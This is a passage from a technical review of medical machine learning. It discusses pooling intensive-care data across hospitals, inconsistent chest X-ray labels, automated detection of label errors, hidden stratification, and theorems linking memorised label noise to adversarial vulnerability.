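| Prediction | Tested on | AUC, trained on the same database | AUC, trained on the other three |
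|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Switzerland | 0.842 | 0.791 |
| Death | Boston | 0.861 | 0.833 |
| Kidney injury | Switzerland | 0.826 | 0.683 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.856 |
| Sepsis | eICU | 0.741 | 0.711 |
| Sepsis | Boston | 0.816 | 0.787 |

In four of these six cases, a network trained without patients from the test database came within about 0.03 of one trained there. The pooled networks also did about as well as networks trained on the single outside database that transferred best, with some exceptions for kidney injury. That makes pooling useful, because a developer can't know in advance which source will suit a future hospital. When Rockenschaub and colleagues added the test database to the pool, the networks generally did as well as or better than those trained on one source.

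They expect robustness to rise as more hospitals become available, because a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one hospital similar to the next one. They suggest this explains why models in earlier eICU studies lost little performance when moved between American regions, since with 208 hospitals, nearly every test hospital resembles one in the training data. They had four databases and did not measure how performance changes as the number grows, so this remains an extrapolation. I think it is plausible, and it is consistent with most of the additions in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

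The pooled networks also often overestimated patients' risks, an error that AUC does not measure. A hospital that acts on the predicted probabilities themselves would have to recalibrate them using data from its own patients.

### How many local patients outside data are worth

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, measured the value of outside data by the number of local patients needed to match it. They used nine databases covering 400,000 patients, and trained linear models and boosted trees rather than deep networks. They tested a model trained on outside data at the target hospital, then trained models on local data alone, using 25, 35, 50 and more patients, until one performed as well.

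For five of the six databases the researchers considered most alike, the outside data were as useful as data from roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. A hospital with more local patients than that did best by adjusting the outside model to them. Once it had about 10,000 to 50,000, the outside data no longer helped. For a Chinese children's hospital, the outside data, nearly all from adults, were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting blood levels of lactate or creatinine.

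They also tried to make pooled models transfer better with anchor regression. For each database $e$ with $n_e$ cases, the method adds to the usual squared error a penalty of

$$(\gamma-1)\,n_e\,\bar r_e^{\,2},$$

where $\bar r_e$ is the model's average error in that database and $\gamma\ge 1$ sets the strength. A model that predicts too high in Boston and too low in Amsterdam therefore pays extra, even if the two errors cancel in the pool. The penalty reduced squared error by about 1% to 3% at several targets. That is small, but at some of them it was worth as much as doubling the number of local patients. Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult, because cross-validation on similar databases picks values too low for very different ones.

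Rockenschaub and colleagues had less success with five other methods for improving transfer, none of which consistently beat ordinary pooled training. More recently, in experiments they call exploratory, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported in *DISCERN* gains over ordinary training in predicting death. AUC rose by 0.036 when they trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-IV, and by 0.035 in the reverse direction.

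*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes the largest pooling effort so far and introduces ICareFM, a general-purpose deep-learning model trained on harmonised intensive-care data. According to Londschien and colleagues, its developers found that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. If this square-root rule holds over a wide range, a hundred times more outside data is worth ten times more local data. Adding hospitals therefore keeps helping, but with steeply diminishing returns.

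### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Most of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the pooled model with. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared it with models each trained on a single database from elsewhere, and tested them all at a site that had supplied no data. Shen and colleagues compared it with a model that already had local data, so adding an outside hospital could only make the training set less like the target hospital's data. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of MIMIC-IV and a European university hospital, likewise finds outside data useful only where local data are scarce or missing.

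The amount of outside data also differs. A single extra hospital with 1,500 stays may be an unlucky choice, as hospital 188 was, but a pool of tens of thousands of stays from many hospitals dilutes the effect of any one bad source.

The kind of model seems to matter less. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the LSTM and logistic regression lost AUC about equally often (22 and 23 times). In the study of MIMIC-IV and the European hospital, logistic regression and similar simple models transferred more reliably than boosted trees and neural networks. Rockenschaub and colleagues' deep networks transferred fairly well, but they were trained on far more varied data. No study here varied the kind of model and the number of hospitals together on a large scale, so it is unclear whether deep networks need pooling more or just benefit more from it.

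The intensive-care results differ from the X-ray results partly because the studies use different metrics. For X-rays, adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of Compton and colleagues' comparisons. The intensive-care studies mostly report AUC at one hospital or database, and AUC does not change when the decision threshold shifts. Data preparation may also matter. Rockenschaub and colleagues converted all four databases to common definitions and filled in missing values, while Shen and colleagues left them missing to preserve the differences between hospitals.

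Finally, some outcomes vary in meaning between hospitals, although death is recorded in much the same way at all of them. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care or routine care. Models built on data from many institutions did well on new data of the same kind but much worse at one particular hospital, where models trained locally by the same method did very well. The likely explanation, according to the researchers, is that the outcome depends on free beds, staffing and local admission rules. If so, this is annotation shift, and adding more hospitals to the training data cannot supply the rules of a hospital that is not included.

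## Chest X-ray labels that differ from one hospital to another

Chest X-ray labels also depend on local habits. In the largest public collections, a computer program labeled most of the images by searching for disease names in the reports that radiologists had written for the patients' doctors.

*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) describes how labelling methods vary. The NIH labels come from NegBio, a program that applies hand-written rules to the report text. The Stanford team wrote its own rule-based program for CheXpert, and the MIMIC team ran both programs on the Boston reports. For PadChest, doctors assigned 27% of the labels by hand, and a neural network assigned the rest from the report text.

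### How errors enter the labels

Negation causes some of the most obvious errors. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a Boston report in which the radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the labelling program marked the X-ray as pneumonia. Uncertainty is harder to handle, because a phrase such as "cannot exclude effusion" means neither yes nor no. CheXpert has a separate category for uncertain findings, whereas the NIH labels often record them as either present or absent, so the same sentence could produce different labels in the two collections. Most programs also give every view in an examination the same labels, even views in which the finding isn't visible.

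Other differences arise when radiologists write the reports. They leave out findings that seem unimportant for the patient's care, and they use different thresholds for calling a finding abnormal. When a radiologist checked a sample of MIMIC's automatic labels, agreement was lowest for an enlarged outline of the heart and the tissue around it, with an F1 score of 0.46. Cohen and colleagues suggest that doctors are unsure how wide a heart must be, relative to the chest, before it matters.

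Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists whether they agreed with the labels on 120 images from each of MIMIC and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC labels and the other with 59%, and each agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia, agreement ranged from 15% to 45%. Rafferty and Rajan picked the images by label, so these figures estimate how often a label assigned by a program is right, but not how many diseased patients the programs missed. In 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist objected to the label, the original report supported the objection, so the program had usually misread a correct report. But the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

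Language models may remove many of the errors made in reading reports. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities, and radiologists then judged its disagreements with the published labels. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, a majority vote of several language models matched the radiologists' labels more closely than the published labels did. Even error-free reading would recover only the findings the radiologist chose to report.

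### Labels from reports and labels from images

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, compared labels based on X-ray images with labels based on the written reports. Two radiologists labelled X-rays of 650 patients in Cambridge, England, without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists labelled the reports without seeing the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the 794 positive image labels were negative in the report, and 40% of the 618 positive report labels were negative in the image.

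Chest X-ray labels differ between hospitals partly because infection, fluid and bleeding can all make the lung look similarly white. A radiologist who knows the patient's history may write "consolidation", while one who sees only the image may write the broader "opacity". Both labels are defensible, so it would be odd to call either one noise.

The choice of labels also changed which classifier looked best. For atelectasis, the classifier that ranked first on report labels came ninth on image labels. For consolidation, the one that ranked first on image labels came 13th on report labels. If one hospital in a pool labels from reports and another from images, the network has to learn two different tasks under the same label name.

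### Which findings transfer between collections

Cohen and colleagues started from a puzzle. They had tested a network trained on NIH images on the Spanish PadChest collection, and Cohen and colleagues give these AUCs in their conference slides:

| Finding | NIH test | PadChest test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
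| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration (a vague term for shadowing in the lung) | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

If the Spanish images were merely unfamiliar, one would expect the AUC to fall for every finding, but it rose by about 0.1 for pneumonia and consolidation. (Krones's NIH networks also scored higher in Spain than at home.)

The team trained networks on each large collection and tested them on the others, using up to 18 labels. Enlarged heart, oedema and effusion transferred best, and infiltration worst. For pneumonia, networks trained elsewhere did well on most collections but poorly on NIH, and the network trained on NIH also did poorly there. This suggests that the NIH pneumonia labels may be unreliable.

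Two other groups had relabelled some of the NIH images, so the team could compare different labels for the same images. For a public competition, a single radiologist marked each image for lung opacity. At Google, three readers judged each image, and all three agreed about opacity in 90% of cases. The two groups' opacity labels matched with an F1 score of 73%. NIH's own pneumonia labels matched the competition's labels with an F1 score of 10%.

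The 10% sounds worse than it is. Cohen and colleagues counted the competition's opacity label as pneumonia, and 32% of its images had that label. In the whole NIH collection, only about 1.3% of images are labelled as pneumonia. F1 is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positives on both sides, so with those frequencies it could not exceed

$$\frac{2\times1.3}{1.3+31.6}\approx 8\%,$$

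even if the competition's radiologists had confirmed every NIH case. (Presumably the pneumonia label was a little more common among the relabelled images.) The low score mostly reflects how much broader "opacity" is than "pneumonia", and is poor evidence that NIH's positive labels are wrong. It is still a warning to anyone who merges the two sets under one heading.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that covariate shift alone cannot explain why some findings transfer and others don't, and that the relation of label to image, $P(y\mid x)$, must differ between collections. They call this concept shift, which is broader than annotation shift because it includes changes caused by disease frequency. They are probably right, but their argument is incomplete because covariate shift can also make some findings harder to detect without affecting others. For example, a different scanner could blur a small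 nodule and leave the outline of the heart intact. The higher pneumonia score in Spain could also mean that the Spanish patients had more obvious disease. The relabelled images are the best evidence for the conclusion, because the images are identical and only the labels can differ.

The team also doubted that better labelling programs would help, because the two programs run on MIMIC almost always agreed. For fracture, the label with the most disagreement, their definite answers differed in only 0.6% of cases. But fractures are rare, and in the images Cohen and colleagues used, Stanford's program found 972 and NegBio found 696. Two programs can also misread the same sentence in the same way. Rafferty and Rajan's audit suggests that better programs would correct a good share of the errors.

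A network trained on all the collections together beat almost every other network. But when the researchers left the test collection out of the pool, the pooled network did worse than one trained on the test collection alone, despite having much more data. They suspect that a network trained locally mainly learns local labelling habits, and they advise hospitals against local training. I think that advice goes too far, because the network also learns about the local scanners and patients, and the experiment cannot separate the benefit of this from the effect of learning the labelling habits.

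Poor transfer alone does not show that labels differ, as Rafferty and Rajan's own results illustrate. One of their networks, trained on NIH images, had an average AUC of 0.91 at NIH, 0.90 on PadChest and 0.51 on CheXpert. That average covered six labels, including effusion and enlarged heart, which had transferred well in Cohen and colleagues' tests on the same collections. Networks trained on the CheXpert labels predicted them with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.85, so those labels are not random. A technical cause seems more likely than a difference in labels. Cohen and colleagues may have protected their networks from such a problem by giving all images the same range of pixel values and randomly rotating, shifting and rescaling the training images.

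### Two hospitals with different thresholds

Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equally to a pool and have similar patients, but A uses a lower severity threshold than B for labeling an image as diseased. Of each hospital's images, 80% fall below both thresholds, 10% between them and 10% above both. A therefore labels 20% of its images as diseased, and B labels 10%. Whichever threshold is taken as correct, the other hospital's images between the two thresholds are mislabeled, and they make up 5% of the pool.

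If the images reveal which hospital they came from, a network can learn both rules and match the label of every new patient at A and B. But if a third hospital with B's brand of scanner and A's threshold installs the network, it will apply B's rule and miss every patient between the two thresholds. These are 10% of the hospital's patients, and half of those its own doctors would call diseased. The same thing will happen at hospital A if it buys B's brand of scanner. Discarding B's healthy images until the disease frequencies match, as Compton and colleagues did, would leave both rules in place.

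If the images do not reveal the hospital, the network is trained on near-identical images with opposite labels. Its best prediction for an image in the gap is a probability of 0.5. A large network can reduce the training loss further by memorising each label through some incidental detail, such as the shape of a rib. A new patient in the gap then gets the label of the most similar training image, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The network's prediction therefore differs from the recorded label for half the patients in the gap, or 5% of all patients.

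A network that memorised nothing and used a single threshold inside the gap would also differ from the recorded label for 5% of patients. Test accuracy is therefore 95% with or without memorising, but small changes to the images can reveal the difference. They change the single-threshold network's answer only for images close to the threshold, whereas a network that memorised labels may give the opposite answer for a close neighbour of almost any image in the gap. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem concerns this kind of vulnerability.

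A developer who compared these networks on pooled test data would choose the one that recognises the hospital, because it scores 100%.

### Relabelling a shared sample

The most direct way to find such a difference is to have both hospitals label the same images. In the example they would agree on 90% of them, which sounds high, but two readers who label at random can also agree often if most patients are healthy. Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen) corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader says "diseased", then

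$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so kappa is 0.16/0.26, or 0.62. Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If only 1% of images lay above both thresholds and 10% still lay between them, the hospitals would agree on 90% of images, as before, but kappa would be 0.15.

The direction of the disagreements is at least as informative. Out of 1,000 shared images, A would call 100 diseased that B calls healthy, and the reverse would never occur. If two equally careful readers disagreed only by mistake, their disagreements would fall about equally in both directions.

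The readers also need the images as well as the reports. Two hospitals that exchange only reports may agree almost perfectly on how to label the text and never notice that their radiologists write down different things. In the Cambridge study, Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit when one reader is uncertain. Kappa for consolidation was 0.94 between two people labelling the same reports, but only about 0.22 between report labels and image labels. Two people labelling images without the patient's history reached 0.67 for effusion and 0.15 for atelectasis. On Boston X-rays, labels from the descriptive part of a report and labels from its conclusion had an average kappa of 0.31.

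### Automated search for suspect labels

Relabelling is expensive, so researchers have tried using a network to find doubtful labels. A common method, confident learning, splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a network trained on the others. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the images carrying that label. An image labelled healthy counts as a likely error if its predicted probability of disease exceeds the average for images labelled diseased. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, then flags that many images, starting with those whose labels have the lowest predicted probability.

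Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, use a simpler ranking. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label, and $p_k$ the probability it gives to class $k$, the score is

$$-\ln p_y-\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

The first term is large when the network's prediction disagrees with the label. The second, the entropy, is large when the prediction is uncertain, so subtracting it ranks clear mistakes above difficult cases that would need several readers. The team simulated relabelling on 26,600 NIH X-rays, 12.7% of which were initially mislabelled. Reaching 90% correct labels took about a third as many new readings as checking images at random, but required correcting only about a fifth of the errors.

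Applying the score to the two-threshold example shows what such a search can miss. The probabilities for clear cases are invented.

| Image | Probability of its recorded label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case, correct label | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Clear case, wrong label | 0.05 | 2.80 |
| In the gap, hospital visible | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| In the gap, hospital not visible | 0.50 | 0 |
| In the gap, hospital not visible, B supplies a fifth of the pool, image from B | 0.20 | 1.11 |

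When the network can identify which hospital an image came from, it learns both labeling rules, and the search for label errors finds the contradictory labels no more suspicious than any others. When it can't, the search ranks them far below obvious mistakes. If hospital B contributed less data, the search flags B's labels as errors. Cleaning the data would then replace B's rule with A's, although nobody has decided which rule is better.

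Confident learning often misses even ordinary label errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares it with a full review of 40,000 scanned document pages, in which 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful. Across eleven models, the method estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. These results may not carry over to X-rays, but few medical collections have had a full review to compare against. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) attributes such misses particularly to classifiers already degraded by label noise.

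The opposite mistake is to flag a correct label because the case is unusual. Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, removed suspect labels from CheXpert and tested the retrained classifier against labels agreed by several radiologists. When they trained on 5% of the data, removing these labels raised the AUC by about 0.03 for enlarged heart and atelectasis. With a quarter of the data or more, removal seemed to make the classifier worse at recognising consolidation. They suggest that some of the removed labels were correct, or at least informative.

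*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two images of moles, one with the wrong label and one that is correctly labelled but hard to recognise. The network's uncertainty about the two followed almost the same course throughout training. To tell such cases apart, the method records the entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, after each pass through the data, counts it as positive if the network's answer matches the label and negative if it does not, and adds up the results. A hard case usually starts negative and turns positive as the network learns it, while a wrong label tends to stay negative. This should help with hard cases that the network eventually learns, but a disease variant too rare for it to learn would presumably stay negative too.

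*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods for training across hospitals without sharing images because much of the evidence for them comes from labels that researchers corrupted themselves. It also points out that when hospitals differ in both images and labelling, it is hard to tell unreliable labels from unfamiliar data.

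### One label for visually different cases

A classifier can fail on rare kinds of case even if every label is correct. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for data in which one label covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. A good average can hide failures on a rare kind of case, just as it can hide failures at one hospital.

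Their main example is pneumothorax in the NIH collection. A radiologist on the team looked through a network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the treatment tube that Zech and colleagues had described as a possible shortcut. The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without, and 80% of the cases in the test set had one. The overall AUC of 0.87 therefore described mainly patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. (The figures don't quite fit together. If all three AUCs use the same healthy images, the overall one should be the weighted average, about 0.91.)

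Label quality can also vary between the hidden groups. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were. The network's AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall. In a longer version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the effect of such label noise using ordinary photographs. They randomised a quarter of the labels for mountains, one of five kinds of scene in a broader class. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points for the class and by 17 for mountains.

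Hidden subgroups in pooled data can look like a disagreement about labels. Suppose one hospital X-rays most of its pneumothorax patients after inserting a drain and another X-rays them before. Both label every image correctly by the same rule, so if they each labelled a shared sample, their kappa would be 1. A classifier trained at the first hospital could still fail at the second if it had learned to detect the drain. An automated search for labelling errors might then flag the untreated cases, and deleting them would remove the patients who most need a diagnosis.

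Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups. Experts can list the variants in advance and label them in the test set, but this finds only the variants they thought of. In a hip-fracture test set labelled this way, a network detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. A radiologist can study the network's errors, as with the drains, but may overlook a rare pattern. A program can group images of one class by their internal features and compare error rates between groups. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the known variants.

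Groups are easier to form from recorded details such as age, sex and scanner, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the details a developer has. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects to grouping by internal features because training encourages networks to discard differences in how an image was taken, so the groups may not reflect those differences. Networks still keep much of this information, however, since Compton and colleagues could recover the hospital almost perfectly from the features of networks trained only to detect disease.

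## Memorised label errors as a cause of adversarial vulnerability

Some wrong labels remain in almost any large pool after second readings and automated searches, and a large network can fit those labels exactly. In benign overfitting, such a network still labels most new cases from the same distribution correctly, although statisticians long assumed that it would predict badly.

*Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that ResNet, a standard network, overfits harmlessly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, but not on ImageNet. Where memorising looks harmless, we need to explain how a network can be wrong at so many training points and right nearly everywhere else.

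### A small region of wrong answers around each error

In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) studied methods simple enough to analyse exactly. One method joins neighbouring training points into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents (simplices). Each corner has the value of its case's label, 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased, and the value changes linearly between corners. The classifier outputs "diseased" wherever the value exceeds ½.

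Suppose everyone inside a triangle is healthy, but one corner has the wrong label, and a classifier interpolates linearly between the labels at the corners. Its output is 1 at the wrong corner and falls to 0 along the opposite side. The output exceeds ½ only in a smaller triangle next to the wrong corner, which covers a quarter of the area. In $d$ dimensions the triangle becomes a simplex and the share is $1/2^d$, so with 100 measurements per patient, the classifier would misclassify a random patient inside the simplex with probability about $10^{-30}$. But moving just over halfway from any point in the simplex towards the wrong corner gives the wrong answer, so a directed search can reliably find this region.

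Belkin and colleagues call such a region a "basin of attraction". They also analyse a method that averages the labels of nearby training cases, with weights that grow without limit as the distance shrinks. It fits every training label, and its accuracy approaches the best possible as the data grow. The basins become more numerous, but their total probability shrinks towards zero. They prove that if label noise occurs everywhere, a large enough training set almost certainly leaves a misclassified point within any chosen distance of every patient. The proof divides the space into small cells and uses the fact that, as the data grow, every cell eventually receives a wrong label.

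Networks tolerate random noise far better than directed perturbations. This is consistent with this explanation but only weak evidence for it, because the classifier in the earlier example, which added up 50,176 weighted pixels, showed the same gap and had not memorised anything.

Belkin and colleagues count a label as wrong if it differs from the best guess for that image. If 30% of patients with a certain faint shadow have the disease, the best guess is "healthy", and the 30% of labels marked "diseased" count as noise even if a laboratory has confirmed every one. Perfect record-keeping would therefore not remove the problem for ambiguous images.

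### Adding wrong labels to MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether memorised errors have this effect in real networks, starting with a toy problem built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to a single image of a 0 or a single image of a 1, then flipped a share of the labels. They trained a four-layer network on these examples and attacked it with perturbations that could change each pixel by up to 64/255 of its range, a large limit.

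The variance of the added noise determined whether the network could memorise the wrong labels. At a variance of 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not single out the mislabelled ones and left them unfitted. Its test error and adversarial error were low. At a variance of 0.5, the network fitted every label, and its test error rose, but its adversarial error rose more.

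The results at the intermediate variance, 0.3, are the most informative. With few wrong labels, the network fitted none of them, and the test and adversarial errors were both zero. With more, it began to memorise them, and the adversarial error climbed rapidly while the test error stayed very low. Wrong labels were therefore harmless until the network fitted them. In a plot of the network's internal features, most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, which supports this explanation.

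The researchers then gave random labels to varying shares of the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. They trained one network on the MNIST digits and three standard designs on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply as the noise increased, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal read from these results that a 121-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 80% adversarial error at a perturbation of 0.004 with 10% label noise, and at 0.001 with 70%. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.004 is about one step in 255, which is too small to see.

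Memorised errors are only part of the cause, so removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

### How many samples guarantee adversarial risk

Belkin and colleagues' theorem does not specify how much data it takes for the damage to appear. Sanyal and colleagues derived that amount, but only for data that fall into small clusters of similar probability, each containing a single true class. Paleka and Sanyal removed both conditions.

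Let $r$ be the largest permitted perturbation and $\eta$ the chance that a training label is wrong, independently of everything else. Their theorem uses three further quantities:

- $C$ is any bounded region of the space of inputs (strictly, a compact set). One can choose it freely.
- $\mu(C)$ is the probability that a random input falls in $C$.
- $N$, the covering number, is the smallest number of balls of radius $r/2$ that together cover $C$. A ball contains every point within $r/2$ of its centre, so two points in the same ball are at most $r$ apart.

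Suppose the number of training samples $m$ satisfies

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that interpolates the training set has

$$R_{\text{adv},r}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{\mu(C)}{4}.$$

The result holds for any network design and any training method, as long as the classifier fits all the labels. The proof for two classes is as follows.

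1. Split $C$ by true label and keep the more probable part, say the healthy one. It holds at least half of $C$'s probability.
2. Cover this part with $N$ balls of radius $r/2$.
3. Discard every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of the part's probability. At most $N$ balls go, so together they hold less than half, and the dense balls that remain hold at least half.
4. Count the training cases in the healthy part. The expected number is at least $\mu(C)m/2$. With $m$ this large, the actual number is at least $\mu(C)m/4$, except with a probability of at most $\delta/2$.
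5. Each of these cases has a chance of at least $\eta/(2N)$ of landing in a given dense ball with a wrong label. The probability that a ball receives no such case is therefore at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2N}\Big)^{\mu(C)m/4}\le e^{-\eta\,\mu(C)\,m/(8N)}\le\frac{\delta}{2N}.$$

6. Add this up over at most $N$ balls. The probability that any dense ball lacks a wrong label is at most $\delta/2$, which brings the total chance of failure to $\delta$.

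Otherwise, every dense ball contains a healthy training case labelled as diseased, and the classifier assigns it that label. All the healthy patients in the ball lie within $r$ of that case. One part holds at least half of $C$, and the dense balls hold at least half of that part, which gives the factor of ¼.

For example, suppose that 100 balls cover all the data ($N=100$, $\mu(C)=1$), 5% of labels are wrong ($\eta=0.05$), and the required certainty is 99% ($\delta=0.01$). The bound is then $16{,}000\times\ln 20{,}000$, or about 158,000 samples. With that many samples, at least a quarter of patients lie within $r$ of a misclassified point, even if the classifier's ordinary error is zero.

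Much of that number comes from the generality of the result. If the data are spread evenly over the 100 balls and each ball contains only one true class, Sanyal and colleagues' older theorem applies, and only about 18,400 samples are enough to make every patient vulnerable, rather than a quarter of them.

One can also choose a smaller region. If a tenth of all inputs are so alike that a single ball covers them, then $N=1$ and $\mu(C)=0.1$. About 8,500 samples then suffice, but the guaranteed risk is only 2.5%.

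### Why real networks are more vulnerable than the theorem requires

For images, $N$ is usually enormous. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, a ball is a cube, and the number of cubes needed to fill the space multiplies with every additional pixel. MNIST images have 784 pixels. For a perturbation of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal's rough estimate is that the theorem would need $10^{784}$ samples, yet the experiments showed a strong effect with 50,000. (An exact count is kinder. A cube of radius 0.1 is 0.2 wide, so five per pixel are enough, and $N$ is $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$. No hospital will collect that many either.)

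Real images fill only a small part of this space, which lowers $N$. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this reduction is enough for the theorem to explain the observed effect. If photographs effectively varied in $k$ directions, $N$ would grow as $(1/r)^k$, so an attacker limited to a quarter of the perturbation could do the same damage only with about $4^k$ times as much label noise. In the CIFAR-10 results, the perturbation fell from 0.004 to 0.001 and the noise rose from 10% to 70%, a factor of 7, which would make $k$ about 1.4. Photographs vary in more than one or two ways, so the observed effect is much stronger than the theorem can explain.

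A better proof cannot close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal describe data spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with $1.01^d$ training samples and any rate of label noise. When patients were spread along a line, a classifier that was wrong only at the mislabelled training points put every patient within reach of an error. On a high-dimensional sphere, the points are so far apart that almost no patient is within reach of an error, and the adversarial risk of such a classifier tends to zero as $d$ grows. With 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion samples.

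A robust classifier that fits all the wrong labels can therefore exist, but ordinary training does not seem to produce one. The likely reason is inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data that lie along a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a wrong label with a T-shaped region whose thin stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head sits just above the line. Ordinary cases lie on the line, so they almost never fall in the stem, but a small upward push moves any case beneath the head into the wrong region.

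The researchers looked for this T shape in a small network trained on 50 points, about 10% of them mislabelled. The points varied widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Along the directions in which the points varied, a perturbation of 0.04 could change the predicted label only near the mislabelled points. Along the direction in which they hardly varied, it could do so almost anywhere, in all three runs. The experiment is very small, and the researchers present the T as an illustration, not as the exact mechanism in large networks.

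Adversarial vulnerability also depends on what a classifier can represent. Sanyal and colleagues construct a problem in which each input lies close to a whole number, and the true label depends on that number's binary digits. A classifier that uses only the nearest whole number cannot separate a mislabelled case from its neighbours. It therefore predicts the majority label, does not fit the wrong labels, and has no ordinary or adversarial error for perturbations below ¼. A classifier that can place intervals anywhere on the line can fit every label and still have no ordinary error, but its adversarial error is at least 10%. A developer who compared the two on training and test accuracy would choose the second, less robust classifier.

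### More data can make the damage worse

One would expect extra data to repair most faults. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that it can do the opposite. They study regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a blood level, instead of a class. Let $\xi_i$ be the error in the recorded value of training case $i$, whose input is $X_i$. Compared with the best possible method, a model that fits every recorded value exactly has an additional adversarial risk of the order of

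$$\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\xi_i^2\Big]dx.$$

The attacker can move each input to the worst training error within radius $r$. If $r$ stays fixed while the training set grows, more training cases fall within that radius, and the worst error among them tends to be worse. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size".

The simulations isolate the effect by comparing several methods on 80 noisy measurements of a known curve. Inputs range from −2 to 2, and the table reports the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

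| Method | Error, no perturbation | Error, perturbation up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.91 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same curve, moved to within 0.3 of each training value | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Weighted average that fits every value | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Value of the nearest training case | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network that fits every value | 0.823 | 2.639 |

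The first three methods differ only at the 80 training points themselves, so their ordinary error is the same. Forcing the curve close to the training values tripled its adversarial error. A looser fit raised this error only slightly, which agrees with the theory that the additional risk disappears if the model is allowed to miss the training values by a large enough margin.

Peng and Yang conclude that no improvement in network design can make an interpolating network optimally robust. When applied to images, their result has the same difficulty as Paleka and Sanyal's theorem. The damage becomes severe when $r$ is of the order of $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training cases and $d$ is the number of pixels. With 50,000 cases and 784 pixels, that is 0.99, almost the whole range from black to white.

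### Uniform noise and human mistakes

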